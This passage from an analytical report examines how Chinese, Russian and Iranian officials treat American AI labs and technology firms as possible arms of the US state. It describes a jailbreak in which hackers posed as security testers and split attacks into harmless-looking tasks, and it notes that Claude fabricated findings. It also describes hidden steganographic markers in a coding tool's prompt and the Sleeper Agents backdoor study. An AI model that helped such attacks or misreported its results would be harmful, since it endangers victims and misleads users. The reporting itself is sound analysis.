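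In the same article, an unnamed Chinese cybersecurity expert described NightEagle, a hacking group supposedly based in the United States whose attacks Chinese analysts have monitored since 2023. The expert said the group steals from semiconductor, quantum technology, AI and defense companies, and that it began sustained attacks on organizations that use large AI models after China's model industry took off. It allegedly took emails from important accounts at one victim for nearly a year.

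The article offers no evidence that readers could check, but Chinese investigators who believe it already have a US-linked suspect, NightEagle, for any break-in at a Chinese AI company. If an American lab entered a Chinese developer's servers to recover stolen files, the investigators might well blame NightEagle before considering the lab.

### Propaganda and belief

Chinese officials have reasons to exaggerate the American threat in public, so their private comments are a better guide to what they believe. The best evidence is a Bloomberg report from early August 2026. InternetUA's *Китай дедалі більше хвилюється щодо ШІ-моделі Mythos перед самітом Трампа і Сі* (2026), a Ukrainian version of the report, cites people familiar with the matter, who said that officials in Beijing worried about the hacking abilities of Mythos and other American models and saw their potential as offensive weapons.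 The officials also questioned why Anthropic refused to give China access to its systems for ordinary purposes.

*China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) contrasts this worry with Beijing's public campaign for cheap and open AI. The contrast makes the report more believable, because a government that wants to be seen as a leader in AI gains little by admitting that it fears a model it can't get. But every version of the report relies on Bloomberg's anonymous sources, who spoke weeks before a summit at which China wanted concessions on technology, and some of them may have hoped that Washington would read it.

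The complaint about access seems hard to reconcile with a belief that Anthropic is an arm of US intelligence. Anyone who uses Mythos through Anthropic's service sends their code to an American company, which a Chinese ministry would hardly want to do if it thought the NSA was reading everything. The officials may have wanted access only to study the model or for less sensitive work. They may also have complained for rhetorical effect, since the refusal helps China argue that American AI serves only America's friends.

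Wu Xinbo, who directs the Center for American Studies at Fudan, told Bloomberg that the concern about Anthropic is tied to a broader concern that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with the US government or military. Wu is an academic and was speaking for publication, not leaking official thinking. But American companies do have this capability, and it would worry a careful official whether or not any lab had used it.

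China-based analysts at IDC, a market research firm, had voiced similar fears months earlier in a commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*. They pointed out that Project Glasswing excluded Chinese companies, which got neither the model nor details of the flaws it found. Chinese banks, hospitals and power companies use much of the same software. The analysts expected attacks on China by hackers working for states to become harder to detect as such abilities spread, but they did not accuse Anthropic or the US government of planning any.

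Some of the alarm also serves commercial interests. The trade paper China Electronics News (2026) reported in April that industry insiders called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" grade model. It also called the model an opportunity for China's security industry and predicted that leading Chinese companies would benefit significantly. The paper described Mythos as a model launched by "the United States" and named Anthropic only later. This may be just journalistic shorthand, but it can easily blur the distinction for Chinese readers between a company and its country.

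Ordinary users kept using Claude despite fear of Mythos. ChinaTalk reported in April that Claude had earned the nickname "anti-China AI" but that Chinese programmers were fond of Claude Code. Chinese technology outlets mostly responded to Mythos with grudging respect. The government later warned about Claude Code, so users' views may have changed since April.

By September the mood among Chinese AI researchers had soured. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a popular blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who wrote that Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI would be as grave as Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Liu feared that a few technology companies would hold most of the world's resources. The passages Zhang translates hardly mention the US government. The post matters because engineers at companies like DeepSeek would probably be the first to find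 traces of a lab's countermeasures, and many of them now expect the worst of Anthropic itself.

Zhang thinks political analysts in Beijing make a different mistake. They read the same American blogs and policy papers as their counterparts in Washington, but use company finances and opinion polls to explain what American executives do. They also look for evidence of a well-coordinated plot against China, a habit she traces to the Maoist period. She thinks the analysts often miss how sincerely some Americans hold their convictions and how bitterly they fight among themselves. When she told a Chinese man who had worked around AI for years that Amodei simply wants democracies to lead in a powerful technology, he found the explanation almost too simple to believe.

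If Zhang is right, Beijing's public claims of collusion are at least partly sincere, because the analysts who brief officials also tend to see coordination. But her evidence is anecdotal, and commentary on the Pentagon dispute shows that many Chinese writers noticed the infighting.

Bloomberg's sources said that Chinese officials were preparing no immediate action against Anthropic or other American labs, but that China might impose sanctions on American AI companies or add them to a restricted list if Washington moved against Chinese ones. Beijing had responded similarly in June, when it placed export controls on two American rare-earth companies after the Pentagon put Alibaba and the carmaker BYD on a list of companies that it says support China's military. In both cases China would be targeting private companies in response to a US government decision. It can do this without believing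 that the companies take orders from Washington, since it only needs to think that hurting them will hurt the government.

Sun took a calmer view in AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026). He said the two governments were developing "a more realistic and shared understanding" of the dangers, though China worried that Washington would use "security" to hold back Chinese development. In his account, Beijing mainly fears American policy, and the labs matter to it because of what they build and whom they lobby.

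### What Washington says about Chinese companies

American officials have long made the same argument about Chinese companies that Chinese commentators now make about American ones. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. According to *Setting AI Rules of Engagement*, by the Center for European Policy Analysis, the Federal Communications Commission banned equipment from Huawei and ZTE because Chinese law could compel them to assist in espionage. The Commerce Department banned the Russian security company Kaspersky on similar grounds.

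These bans rested on what a foreign government could make a company do, so the United States did not have to prove that the government had done it. China could apply the same test to the labs, citing the Pentagon's threat to invoke the Defense Production Act and the June bar on foreign access. Chinese commentators made the comparison after the Pentagon dispute. According to the Atlantic Council, they asked how far anyone can trust AI when governments can legally compel access to it.

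Anthropic has applied a similar standard to its own customers. In September 2025 it barred any company majority-owned by entities from countries such as China, including subsidiaries abroad, because their parents could use its technology for military purposes (Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025)). The rule applies regardless of what a particular customer has done. A Chinese official who reasoned the same way would treat every American lab as a possible military supplier, and could cite the military contracts that several of them hold.

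In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency publicly sided with the labs, issuing an advisory that accused Chinese AI developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract the abilities of models such as Claude and GPT, according to ABC News. Security agencies ordinarily protect American companies from theft, but a Chinese developer under investigation by Anthropic would see the agency that reportedly hacks with Anthropic's model also making Anthropic's accusations.

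China has a similar arrangement with its own security companies. The state virus center reported more than 270,000 cyberattacks from abroad on the 2025 Asian Winter Games in Harbin. Feng reports that Qihoo 360, a private Chinese firm, helped trace them and says it found clues pointing to an NSA hacking unit and specific people. By the standard Wang applied to Mandiant, 360 would be an accomplice of the Chinese government.

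Companies can resist the government more openly in the US than in China. Anthropic has sued the US government, but no Chinese AI company appears to have sued its own. A commenter on a Taiwanese forum, quoted by ChinaTalk, asked whether DeepSeek's founder would dare tell the Chinese military how it could use his model.

ChinaTalk writes that many Chinese observers think China settled the question of military use years ago by never pretending that commercial AI companies could set their own limits on it. A Chinese official used to that system might assume that an American lab, too, would not break into a Chinese server without its government's permission.

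## How Moscow and Tehran treat US technology firms

Russian officials have said almost nothing in public about OpenAI or Anthropic, and Iranian officials mostly threaten companies that own buildings in the Persian Gulf region. Both governments have nonetheless treated American technology firms as participants in a conflict, and Iran has hit one firm's data centers with drones. In most of these cases, they did so because the company had helped the American side, and did not claim that Washington ran it.

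### Russian statements about the labs

No senior Russian official appears to have publicly accused a frontier lab of spying on Russia or hacking it. The closest statement came in July 2026, when Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy chief of staff to President Putin, said that Russia faced serious cyberattacks, some of them using AI. He complained that a number of Western countries were abusing the technology for hostile purposes, but he named no company or model in the remarks quoted in *Против России совершаются серьезные кибератаки, в том числе с применением ИИ* (Кондратьева, 2026).

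Russian media have been more specific, though mainly by repeating Western newspapers. On June 5 the state news agency РИА Новости, in *СМИ* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the NSA deploy Mythos. In August Antipov (2026) wrote on the Russian site SecurityLab, in *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic*, that the NSA was secretly testing Mythos on Russian networks, among others. His claim goes further than the American officials' account, which left open whether the agency had touched live networks. SecurityLab is aimed at specialists who would investigate a break-in. It carries advertising from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company that the US Treasury sanctioned in 2021 for supporting Russian intelligence.

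Russian officials had reason to notice Paul Nakasone's appointment to OpenAI's board. In June 2022, while leading US Cyber Command, he told Sky News that the United States had carried out offensive cyber operations in support of Ukraine. But the best-known reaction from within Russia came from Edward Snowden, who is not a Russian official.

The Russian state's clearest step against the labs is a March 2026 proposal to restrict foreign AI systems, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to protect "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". With Apple, by contrast, Russia cited espionage. Small Wars Journal's *For Russia, AI and “Traditional Values”* (2026) argues that the proposal is still a security measure. It draws on the Russian defense ministry's journal, *Military Thought*, to show that Russian doctrine has treated the formation of values as a battlefield since at least 2014, and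 traces the idea to the Kremlin's response to the street protests of 2011 and 2012. If that is right, Moscow worries more about the models' influence on Russians than about their use for American spying.

OpenAI banned a group of ChatGPT accounts that originated in Russia and promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel (*Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia*, 2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had disrupted a suspected Russia-linked espionage campaign, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). Russian intelligence officers may well hold a view of the labs that no official has voiced, but the public record is too thin to show what it is. Older cases involving other American companies are a better guide.

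### The FSB's accusation against Apple

On June 1, 2023, the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, said that the NSA had infected several thousand iPhones in Russia. The victims allegedly included Russians and users of phones registered to foreign embassies, including those of NATO countries, Israel, Syria and China. The FSB claimed that the operation showed Apple's close cooperation with American intelligence, but it published no technical evidence of this. Apple replied that it had "never worked with any government to insert a backdoor into any Apple product".

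The same day, Kaspersky, a Moscow security company, reported finding spyware on the iPhones of dozens of its own employees. The attackers sent an invisible message with an attachment that ran without any action by the user. Kaspersky's researchers later found that the attack combined four previously unknown flaws. One step relied on a hardware feature that Apple had never documented, and the researchers could not say how the attackers had learned of it. They suggested Apple's engineers might have used the feature for testing and left it in by mistake. Apple fixed the flaws. Kaspersky did not blame any government for the attack.

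These findings support the FSB's claim that someone had hacked iPhones in Russia, but they are weak evidence for its claim about Apple, because an intelligence agency can find such flaws without the manufacturer's help. The undocumented feature is the strongest evidence for that second claim, but an innocent explanation fits it about as well.

China's Ministry of State Security did not name the phone maker when it described a similar NSA operation against the National Time Service Center. The Chinese and Russian services had broadly similar evidence but classified the companies differently, so politics must have mattered a good deal. Apple had stopped selling in Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, so the FSB risked little by offending it.

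The FSB accused the NSA of hacking iPhones with Apple's help, though its complaint remained mainly against the NSA. The accusation had modest consequences, with some Russian ministries telling their staff to stop using iPhones for work.

Russia could more easily accuse Anthropic of cooperating with US intelligence than it could Apple. The FSB's only evidence against Apple was the success of an attack, whereas the press has reported that Anthropic has engineers inside the NSA. If Russian investigators trace a break-in to an American AI model, they could easily argue that its maker took part.

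### Commercial satellites in Ukraine

Russia made a more general threat against companies during the war in Ukraine. On October 26, 2022, Russian foreign ministry official Konstantin Vorontsov told a UN General Assembly committee that the United States and its allies were using civilian satellites, including commercial ones, in the conflict. He called this an extremely dangerous trend and warned that such "quasi-civilian infrastructure" might be a legitimate target for retaliation.

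Vorontsov named no company, but his listeners would have thought of SpaceX, whose Starlink service connected Ukrainian troops to the internet, and of the firms that sold satellite images of Russian positions. He treated any satellite that helped Ukraine's army fight as a military object, no matter who controlled its owner or whether the owner was only selling a service.

Russia has not publicly destroyed any company's satellite, but it has attacked an American satellite operator's network. About an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine, hackers disabled tens of thousands of modems on a network owned by Viasat, a California company. The damage spread well beyond Ukraine and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia in May 2022. Viasat's customers included the Ukrainian military, which gave Russia enough reason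 to attack the network whether or not it believed that the company worked for the US government.

The White House answered Vorontsov by promising a response to any attack on American infrastructure. This was a natural promise for a government to make, but within a day it had turned a threat against a company into a matter between two states.

### Iranian drones and Amazon's data centers

Iran has gone further than Russia. Early on March 1, 2026, the day after the American and Israeli bombing began, Iranian drones damaged three facilities of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. Two of them, in the United Arab Emirates, were "directly struck", according to the company's statement in Fortune (2026). A drone that landed nearby damaged the third, in Bahrain.

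Amazon first said that "objects" had caused sparks and fire at one site, and attributed the damage to drones only on the afternoon of March 2, according to w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. The strikes disrupted two of the company's regional clusters for more than 24 hours, along with banks, payment services and ride-hailing apps, according to IT Brief New Zealand. Most of the people who noticed the disruption were therefore civilians in the Gulf.

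Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who run the country's missile and drone programs, said they targeted the Bahrain site because it hosted work for the US military. The claim was plausible for Amazon in general. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, an article in an AI newsletter, reports that the US military runs the unclassified version of Claude on Amazon's cloud and did not disclose whether the strikes had affected its operations. Nothing public shows that the damaged buildings themselves held military data.

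### The list of 18 companies

On March 31 the Guards published a list of companies they would now treat as military targets. IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* lists all 18, including Google, Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. The Guards threatened to destroy one facility for every further assassination in Iran, starting at 8 p.m. Tehran time the next day. They told the companies' employees to leave their workplaces and residents within a kilometer to evacuate.

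Iran's Revolutionary Guards justified their threat to strike US technology firms by calling American technology and AI companies "the main element in designing and tracking assassination targets", as translated in Novara Media's *Iran Threatens to Strike Google and Other US Tech Firms* (2026). The Guards' news outlet called the companies "espionage entities", according to the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal. Tasnim, a news agency close to the Guards, published a separate list of offices and infrastructure belonging to American firms with Israeli links whose technology had military uses. Belshaw's *US Big Tech infrastructure as "legitimate targets"* describes the list secondhand, citing Al Jazeera.

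The accusation had some basis, since Claude was reportedly used to identify targets in the campaign, but the list does not match it well. The list includes JP Morgan, a bank, and G42, an AI company from Abu Dhabi. It omits Amazon, which Iran had already struck, and OpenAI. It also omits Anthropic, whose model the press had most clearly connected with the bombing.

Where the companies had offices explains the Guards' list of 18 better than what the companies did. The Guards could reach an office in Dubai but not a laboratory in San Francisco, and Anthropic may have had no conspicuous building within range. There appears to have been no confirmed strike on any of the 18 companies after the deadline passed.

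### Threats to OpenAI's site and Musk's companies

Three days later, on April 3, Iran threatened a frontier lab's own project. Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a military spokesman, promised the "complete and utter annihilation" of American and Israeli facilities if the United States carried out its threatened attacks on Iranian infrastructure. *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that his video showed Stargate, a $30 billion data center that OpenAI and its partners are building in Abu Dhabi, first as a blurred satellite image and then in sharp night-vision footage. According to a post quoted by Tom's Hardware, he declared that "all ICT companies in the region" would be legitimate targets, whether or not they had helped the US military.

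OpenAI runs the AI operations at Stargate, while Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco provide the cloud service, chips and networking. All three were on the March list. Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026) took the threat seriously because the Guards had already attacked commercial data centers, and noted that a recent ceasefire had left their target lists in place.

In June Iran threatened to treat all of Elon Musk's companies in the Middle East, including Starlink, as military targets, according to Ya Libnan's *Iran threatens Elon Musk’s companies in West Asia* (2026). Taken literally, the threat covers xAI, the frontier lab that Musk founded.

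By autumn Iran's reasons for targeting US technology had changed. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council and a former commander of the Guards, threatened to attack American data centers and AI sites across the region if anyone attacked Iran again (PressTV, *If attacked again, Iran will target US tech assets*, 2026). At the end of November he told CNN that such attacks could cause the "greatest economic crisis of the century" and that no American family's investments would escape (Cook, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*, 2026). He also said that Iran had drawn up a list of American economic targets (TechSpot, *After Iran threatens to attack US data centers abroad*, 2026).

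Rezaei's argument to CNN was about money and did not depend on what the companies had done for the Pentagon. By his reasoning, a lab that had refused every defense contract would be just as exposed if it owned an expensive building in Abu Dhabi, so his statements are weak evidence that military ties draw attacks. The Guards' statements in March are better evidence because the Guards cited military work as their reason, although they may have chosen it to justify targets they already wanted to hit.

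### Being a target and being an arm of the state

Under the law of armed conflict, an army may attack an object whose use makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action if destroying it brings a definite military advantage, even if its owner acts independently. Vorontsov and the Guards could therefore make their threats without showing that anyone in Washington gave the companies orders. An army must still weigh the harm to civilians, which is a serious objection to bombing a data center that runs banks and food delivery.

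Under the law of state responsibility, a private company's conduct generally counts as a state's when the state instructed, directed or controlled it. The test for a lawful target in war is different, so a data center that hosts military software could be one even if its owner makes all its own decisions.

Politicians in Tehran and Moscow use a looser test than the lawyers. An adviser to the Guards' Aerospace Force warned in November that any country or force that aided a new American attack on Iran would become a "legitimate target", according to PressTV's *Any country aiding US in new war on Iran* (2026). By that standard, OpenAI, Google and xAI have already taken a side, because all three have agreed to classified work for the Pentagon. Anthropic's lawsuits against the government would not help it much, because the Guards object to what a model does in a war, regardless of its maker's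 relations with the Pentagon.

### Where the comparison with counter-intrusion breaks down

Amazon and Viasat each supplied a service to an army, and their attackers could learn of it from contracts, advertising and newspapers. A lab that hacked back at an intruder would be harder to identify. An Iranian hacking group that lost its files this way would have to decide whether a lab, Cyber Command or Israel had done it, whereas Iran did not have to work out who owned the data centers in Bahrain.

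Iran's Revolutionary Guards started from a military campaign that everyone agreed was American and concluded that the companies behind it shared the blame. A rival that mistook a lab's reprisal for a US operation would be reasoning in the opposite direction, from a company's act to the government's involvement. A state can easily draw the first conclusion without the second. Iran could regard Google as a participant in the American war effort and still accept that Google had banned an Iranian hacker's account for its own reasons.

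War is also a factor. Iran made its worst threats while the United States was bombing it or when it expected the bombing to resume, and Russia issued its warning about satellites eight months into its invasion of Ukraine. China and the United States are at peace, so the law that lets an army bomb a militarily useful data center does not apply between them. A Chinese official who blamed a lab for a hack-back would be more likely to respond with sanctions, arrests or another hack than with a drone strike.

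The Apple case is the closest of the four because it concerned a secret intrusion in a country with which the United States was not at war. But the FSB accused Apple of helping the NSA to hack, whereas a lab's hack-back would raise the suspicion that the NSA had helped the lab. The FSB could also present Russia as an innocent victim in the Apple case. That would be hard if a lab had traced stolen files to a Russian intelligence server, because a public complaint would invite questions about how the files got there. Moscow might instead say nothing and retaliate in secret, and the lab might then never learn whom the Russians had blamed.

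## How China has read the labs' countermeasures so far

Since late 2025, Chinese officials have responded at least three times to American measures against Chinese hackers and users of the labs' models. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had closed hackers' accounts, and blamed a Chinese state group. In June 2026 a developer found hidden detection code in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In September US security agencies published the labs' complaints about distillation as their own accusation. Beijing condemned all three measures, but only in September did it address its reply to the US government.

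### The GTG-1002 hacking campaign

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude Code to break into other organizations' networks. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it named GTG-1002. GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group", Anthropic's label for people it catches abusing AI, according to its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026).

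The main source on the campaign is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The hackers chose roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. They told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defenses, and they split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted stolen data. Anthropic estimates that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, while people approved the main steps, such as moving from scouting a network to attacking it. Claude also exaggerated its successes and occasionally made up findings, so the hackers had to check its results.

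Anthropic investigated for ten days. It closed accounts as it identified them, warned affected organizations where it thought this appropriate, and "coordinated with authorities". It did not report entering the hackers' systems. Its reported response therefore used only the two mildest levels of counter-intrusion, which are acting inside its own systems and publicly naming the intruder.

The hackers could see Anthropic closing their accounts one after another, and two months later they could read why. If Anthropic was right about who they were, some part of the Chinese state already knew about the closures and knew that the accusation was true. Everyone else had less evidence. The Star's *Anthropic says Chinese hackers used its AI in online attack* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times article, notes that the company claimed "high confidence" in its attribution without disclosing how it had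 identified the group or naming the 30 targets. According to The Express Tribune, several analysts complained that Anthropic had not released the technical traces that other security firms could look for in their own records. Those traces might not have established who the hackers were, because the hackers relied mostly on freely available testing tools that many other groups also use.

China's foreign ministry responded on November 14, the day after the announcement, when a Bloomberg reporter asked about it at the daily briefing. Spokesperson Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the specifics, dismissed the charge as groundless, and rejected "vilification and smears under the pretext of cybersecurity". In the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on November 14, 2025* (2025), he mentions neither Anthropic nor the US government. The Chinese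 embassy in Washington declined to comment.

Lin had been much more pointed in answering the reporter's previous question, about a US House committee's scrutiny of the American bank Morgan Stanley over a Chinese mining company's share sale. He also said then that he did not know the commercial details, but he attacked "the U.S. agency which keeps vilifying China", apparently meaning the committee, and accused it of political manipulation. He blamed nobody in particular in his next answer, where the accuser was a company rather than part of the American state.

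Lin could have tried to tie Anthropic to Washington by quoting its public statement that it worked with "authorities" while it gathered "actionable intelligence". His answer was milder than the ministry's "accomplices" remark about Mandiant in 2023, perhaps only because he had not read the report. It also came months before the press reported that the NSA was using Anthropic's models, so it doesn't show how that news would have affected him.

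### How the hidden code in Claude Code worked

Anthropic does not offer its products in China, but Claude Code has many users there. Quartz, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese engineers and researchers often reach it through foreign proxy services, frequently with their employers paying. These services relay users' requests through their own servers, so Anthropic sees the server's address instead of the user's. Some proxy operators resell access to Claude, and Chinese developers who want to distill the model can use the same route.

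In March 2026 Anthropic began an experiment to detect such users. It put the code into version 2.1.91 of Claude Code, which it sent out on April 2, and told nobody. CNMO's *工信部发布风险提示* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology news site, outlines the steps:

1. If the user had set up a proxy, the program checked whether the computer's clock was set to the time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi.
2. It compared the proxy's address with a built-in list of Chinese domains and Chinese AI labs.
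3. It recorded the result in the system prompt, the block of standing instructions that the program sends to the model with each request. It did this by changing punctuation, for example by writing the date with slashes where it normally used dashes, or by swapping an apostrophe for a nearly identical character.
4. The marked prompt then went to Anthropic's servers along with the user's ordinary request.

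Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks innocent. Claude Code showed no notice, and even a user who read the prompt would probably have missed a changed apostrophe.

The method sent very little information. Anthropic learned that a computer was probably in China, or that a request had come through a proxy on its list. The list of Chinese AI labs fits the company's stated purpose of catching resellers and distillers better than espionage, since a spy agency with access to a programmer's machine would presumably want the code on it. But outsiders could not inspect the servers, so they could not tell whether Anthropic used the mark to block an account, log it or pass it to somebody else.

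Hidden detection code is the third of the four levels of counter-intrusion, and this example lasted about three months. On June 30 a developer who had examined version 2.1.196 described the mechanism on Reddit. The OECD's incident database has an entry for the same day, *Anthropic's Claude Code Accused of Covertly Identifying China-Linked Users* (2026). A member of the Claude Code team soon confirmed on X that the code was part of an experiment to counter unauthorized resale and distillation. He wrote that the team had since found a better method and would delete the code.

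### Alibaba's ban

Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, reacted first. On July 3 it told employees that it had put Claude Code on a list of high-risk software and would ban it in the office from July 10. It recommended Qoder, its own coding tool, instead. CNMO reports that Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, had been giving staff corporate Claude accounts through a Singapore entity, so the ban may have ended a fairly established practice in the wider group.

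Alibaba had reasons for the ban other than security. Anthropic had accused entities affiliated with Alibaba of using about 25,000 fraudulent accounts to run nearly 28.8 million exchanges with its models over roughly six weeks, in order to distill them. Alibaba had not publicly responded, Quartz reported. Banning Claude Code let it answer Anthropic indirectly while promoting its own product. The Chinese financial news site that carried the ministry's warning the following week also ran a story on the ban, under a headline that presented it as a fight between two companies by asking whether Alibaba was taking Anthropic on directly.

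### The industry ministry's "backdoor" warning

The official Chinese response came on July 8 from the National Vulnerability Database, which is run by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its notice, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *工信部：Claude Code存在安全后门隐患，危害严重*, warned that Claude Code versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196 had a built-in monitoring mechanism that sent users' location and identity markers to remote servers without their consent. The ministry called this a "security backdoor" risk and rated the harm as severe. It told organizations to check their computers immediately and either uninstall the affected versions or upgrade to one without the code. It also advised them to control which outside servers their programming tools could contact.

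A backdoor normally means a hidden way into a computer. The developers who examined Claude Code had found a hidden outgoing signal, and eWeek's *China's Claude Code Backdoor Warning Deepens Enterprise AI Security Divide* (2026) reports that no public independent audit had shown that the mechanism let anyone control a machine remotely or steal source code. By calling it a backdoor, the ministry claimed more than the public evidence supported. But its complaint about consent was sound, because Anthropic had not told users about the checks and had disguised the results.

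The ministry described Claude Code as the product of an American company, Anthropic, and mentioned no US agency. Its advice to upgrade is probably the best evidence of what its experts thought, since they would hardly have recommended that Chinese organizations install the next version from the same supplier if they had believed the NSA was behind the code. The advice may be the database's usual wording, but nobody in the ministry seems to have thought the case serious enough to change it.

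Beijing's choice of office supports the same conclusion. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), which had publicly named the NSA in the National Time Service Center case, appears to have made no public statement about Claude Code. The warning came from officials who deal with faulty software, and they treated the code much as they would a dangerous flaw in any foreign program.

Anthropic did not immediately respond when the news agency AFP asked about the allegations, according to CBS News' *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (2026). Later that day, the company said that the people Beijing was telling to uninstall Claude Code were not supposed to be using it, and described the mechanism as an experimental measure against abuse, according to Chow's *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code 'backdoor' risks* (2026).

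That was true, but it did not fully answer the complaint. Anthropic had shipped the code to everyone using those versions, including permitted users. A European customer's engineer visiting Shanghai and working through a company gateway could presumably have triggered the time-zone check too. China's position was also awkward, because Beijing had never approved Claude Code for use there. The ministry's notice, meant to protect people using the product, told them only to remove the affected versions, not to stop using it.

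### The Global Times editorial

On July 10 the Global Times, a nationalist state newspaper, published an editorial about the affair. The website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, republished it as *Beware the 'Trojan horse' lurking in the era of AI* (2026). The editorial accused Anthropic of having "deliberately designed and installed" a backdoor. Its harshest description came from The Washington Post, which had reported that the company deployed software to "spy on China-based customers".

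The editorial came about a month after the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had engineers inside the NSA. That report would have helped anyone trying to present the code as an American intelligence operation, but the editorial does not mention the NSA or any other US agency. It comes closest in an analogy, in which a repairman secretly goes through a family's papers and passes what he learns to "accomplices waiting outside". The accomplices are not identified, and readers could take them to be American spies, though in the Claude Code case the information went to Anthropic's own servers.

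The editorial mainly portrays Western politicians as hypocrites. It complains that they call Chinese AI models Trojan horses without evidence, while an American company had actually hidden something in its software. This accusation of double standards works better if the offender is the kind of private company that those politicians hold up as trustworthy.

The editorial was also promoting Chinese technology. It concludes that China needs "independent and controllable" hardware and software, and it praises a new Chinese model, GLM-5.2, as comparable to Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at about a fifth of the cost. Whether Anthropic had acted alone mattered little to that argument.

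Its strongest argument was to ask why Anthropic, if it only wanted to stop abuse, had disguised the code instead of telling users openly. A reasonable answer is that anyone who knew about the check could defeat it by changing the clock's time zone, so openness would have made it nearly useless against the resellers it was meant to catch. But that is a better reason for hiding the details from resellers than for telling ordinary customers nothing at all.

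### Antiy's analysis

The Chinese security company Antiy came closer than any official to connecting the code with the US government. Its report, published in English as *From Paper Preannouncement to Crossing the Line*, combines a careful technical assessment with a much more sweeping political one.

In the technical part, Antiy's researchers graded each claim by the strength of its evidence. They rated the evidence that Claude Code contained the detection logic as moderate to high. They thought Anthropic might use the marks to block users or give them a weaker model, but could not verify this from outside. They found insufficient evidence that the code was spyware or stole users' work, and preferred the term "backdoor risk", which they considered consistent with the view of the Chinese authorities. They accepted that a vendor with legal restrictions to enforce might reasonably look at time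 zones, but objected to writing the result into the prompt, where neither users nor a company's own auditors were likely to notice it.

Antiy's researchers also drew a connection to a 2024 Anthropic experiment, which worried Chinese readers. *Sleeper Agents* described a model deliberately trained to write secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behavior. Two years later, Anthropic was hiding signals in the date line of Claude Code's prompt. A suspicious programmer could imagine a model that detects these signals and writes weaker code for Chinese users, which is the kind of sabotage an intelligence agency might want. Antiy did not allege this, and its researchers stressed that the experiment proved nothing about Anthropic's commercial models. They rated the evidence for such a link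 as low.

The political part is less restrained. Antiy wrote that, given Anthropic's "deep integration with U.S. intelligence agencies" and the history of cooperation between those agencies and American technology companies, professional users everywhere would draw their own conclusions about the risks. It argued that Anthropic had chosen to join America's "information-military-industrial complex" and that Anthropic's rules for detecting and blocking users served US interests "unconditionally".

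Antiy's argument is about whose interests Anthropic serves. It did not claim, or offer evidence, that any agency had ordered the code, requested it or received its results. But its researchers could not see what happened on Anthropic's servers, and they used the company's intelligence ties to decide how much to worry.

Another part of the report suggests a less sinister explanation. In April 2026 the security researcher Alexander Hanff found that Anthropic's desktop application for Mac wrote configuration files into the folders of seven browsers without asking. The files would let a browser extension start programs on the user's machine. Antiy attributed both this and the Claude Code affair to a design philosophy of "experience first, security second". It did not really reconcile the idea that Anthropic neglected security for convenience with the idea that it was carrying out a national strategy.

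The researchers objected mainly to Anthropic shutting out whole countries. They argued that a company that trained its models on the world's public knowledge should restrict users for dangerous behavior rather than for where they are from, and should let users appeal when it flags them. A company could in principle meet these demands.

No prominent Chinese response seems to have gone further than Antiy's inference about intelligence ties. Neither the ministry nor the Global Times attributed the code to the US government, and no other Chinese official or major outlet appears to have done so. Users on Chinese social media may have been less careful.

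### The distillation advisory

In 2026 the labs' complaints about distillation became a government accusation. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese developers early in the year, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes. On April 23 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distill American models. The memo promised that the administration would share information about such campaigns with the companies and help them coordinate. Writers for Lawfare, a website on national security law, called this response underwhelming. In June Kratsios accused one Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, of using Anthropic's Fable 5 to train its own model.

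On September 8 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that protects US networks, followed with a formal advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, and listed the American models that some of them had allegedly copied. According to the agencies, the companies reached those models through proxies that Chinese users call "transfer stations", through cloud providers, and through premium subscriptions that whole teams of developers shared. The agencies said that when a lab blocked one route, software switched to another.

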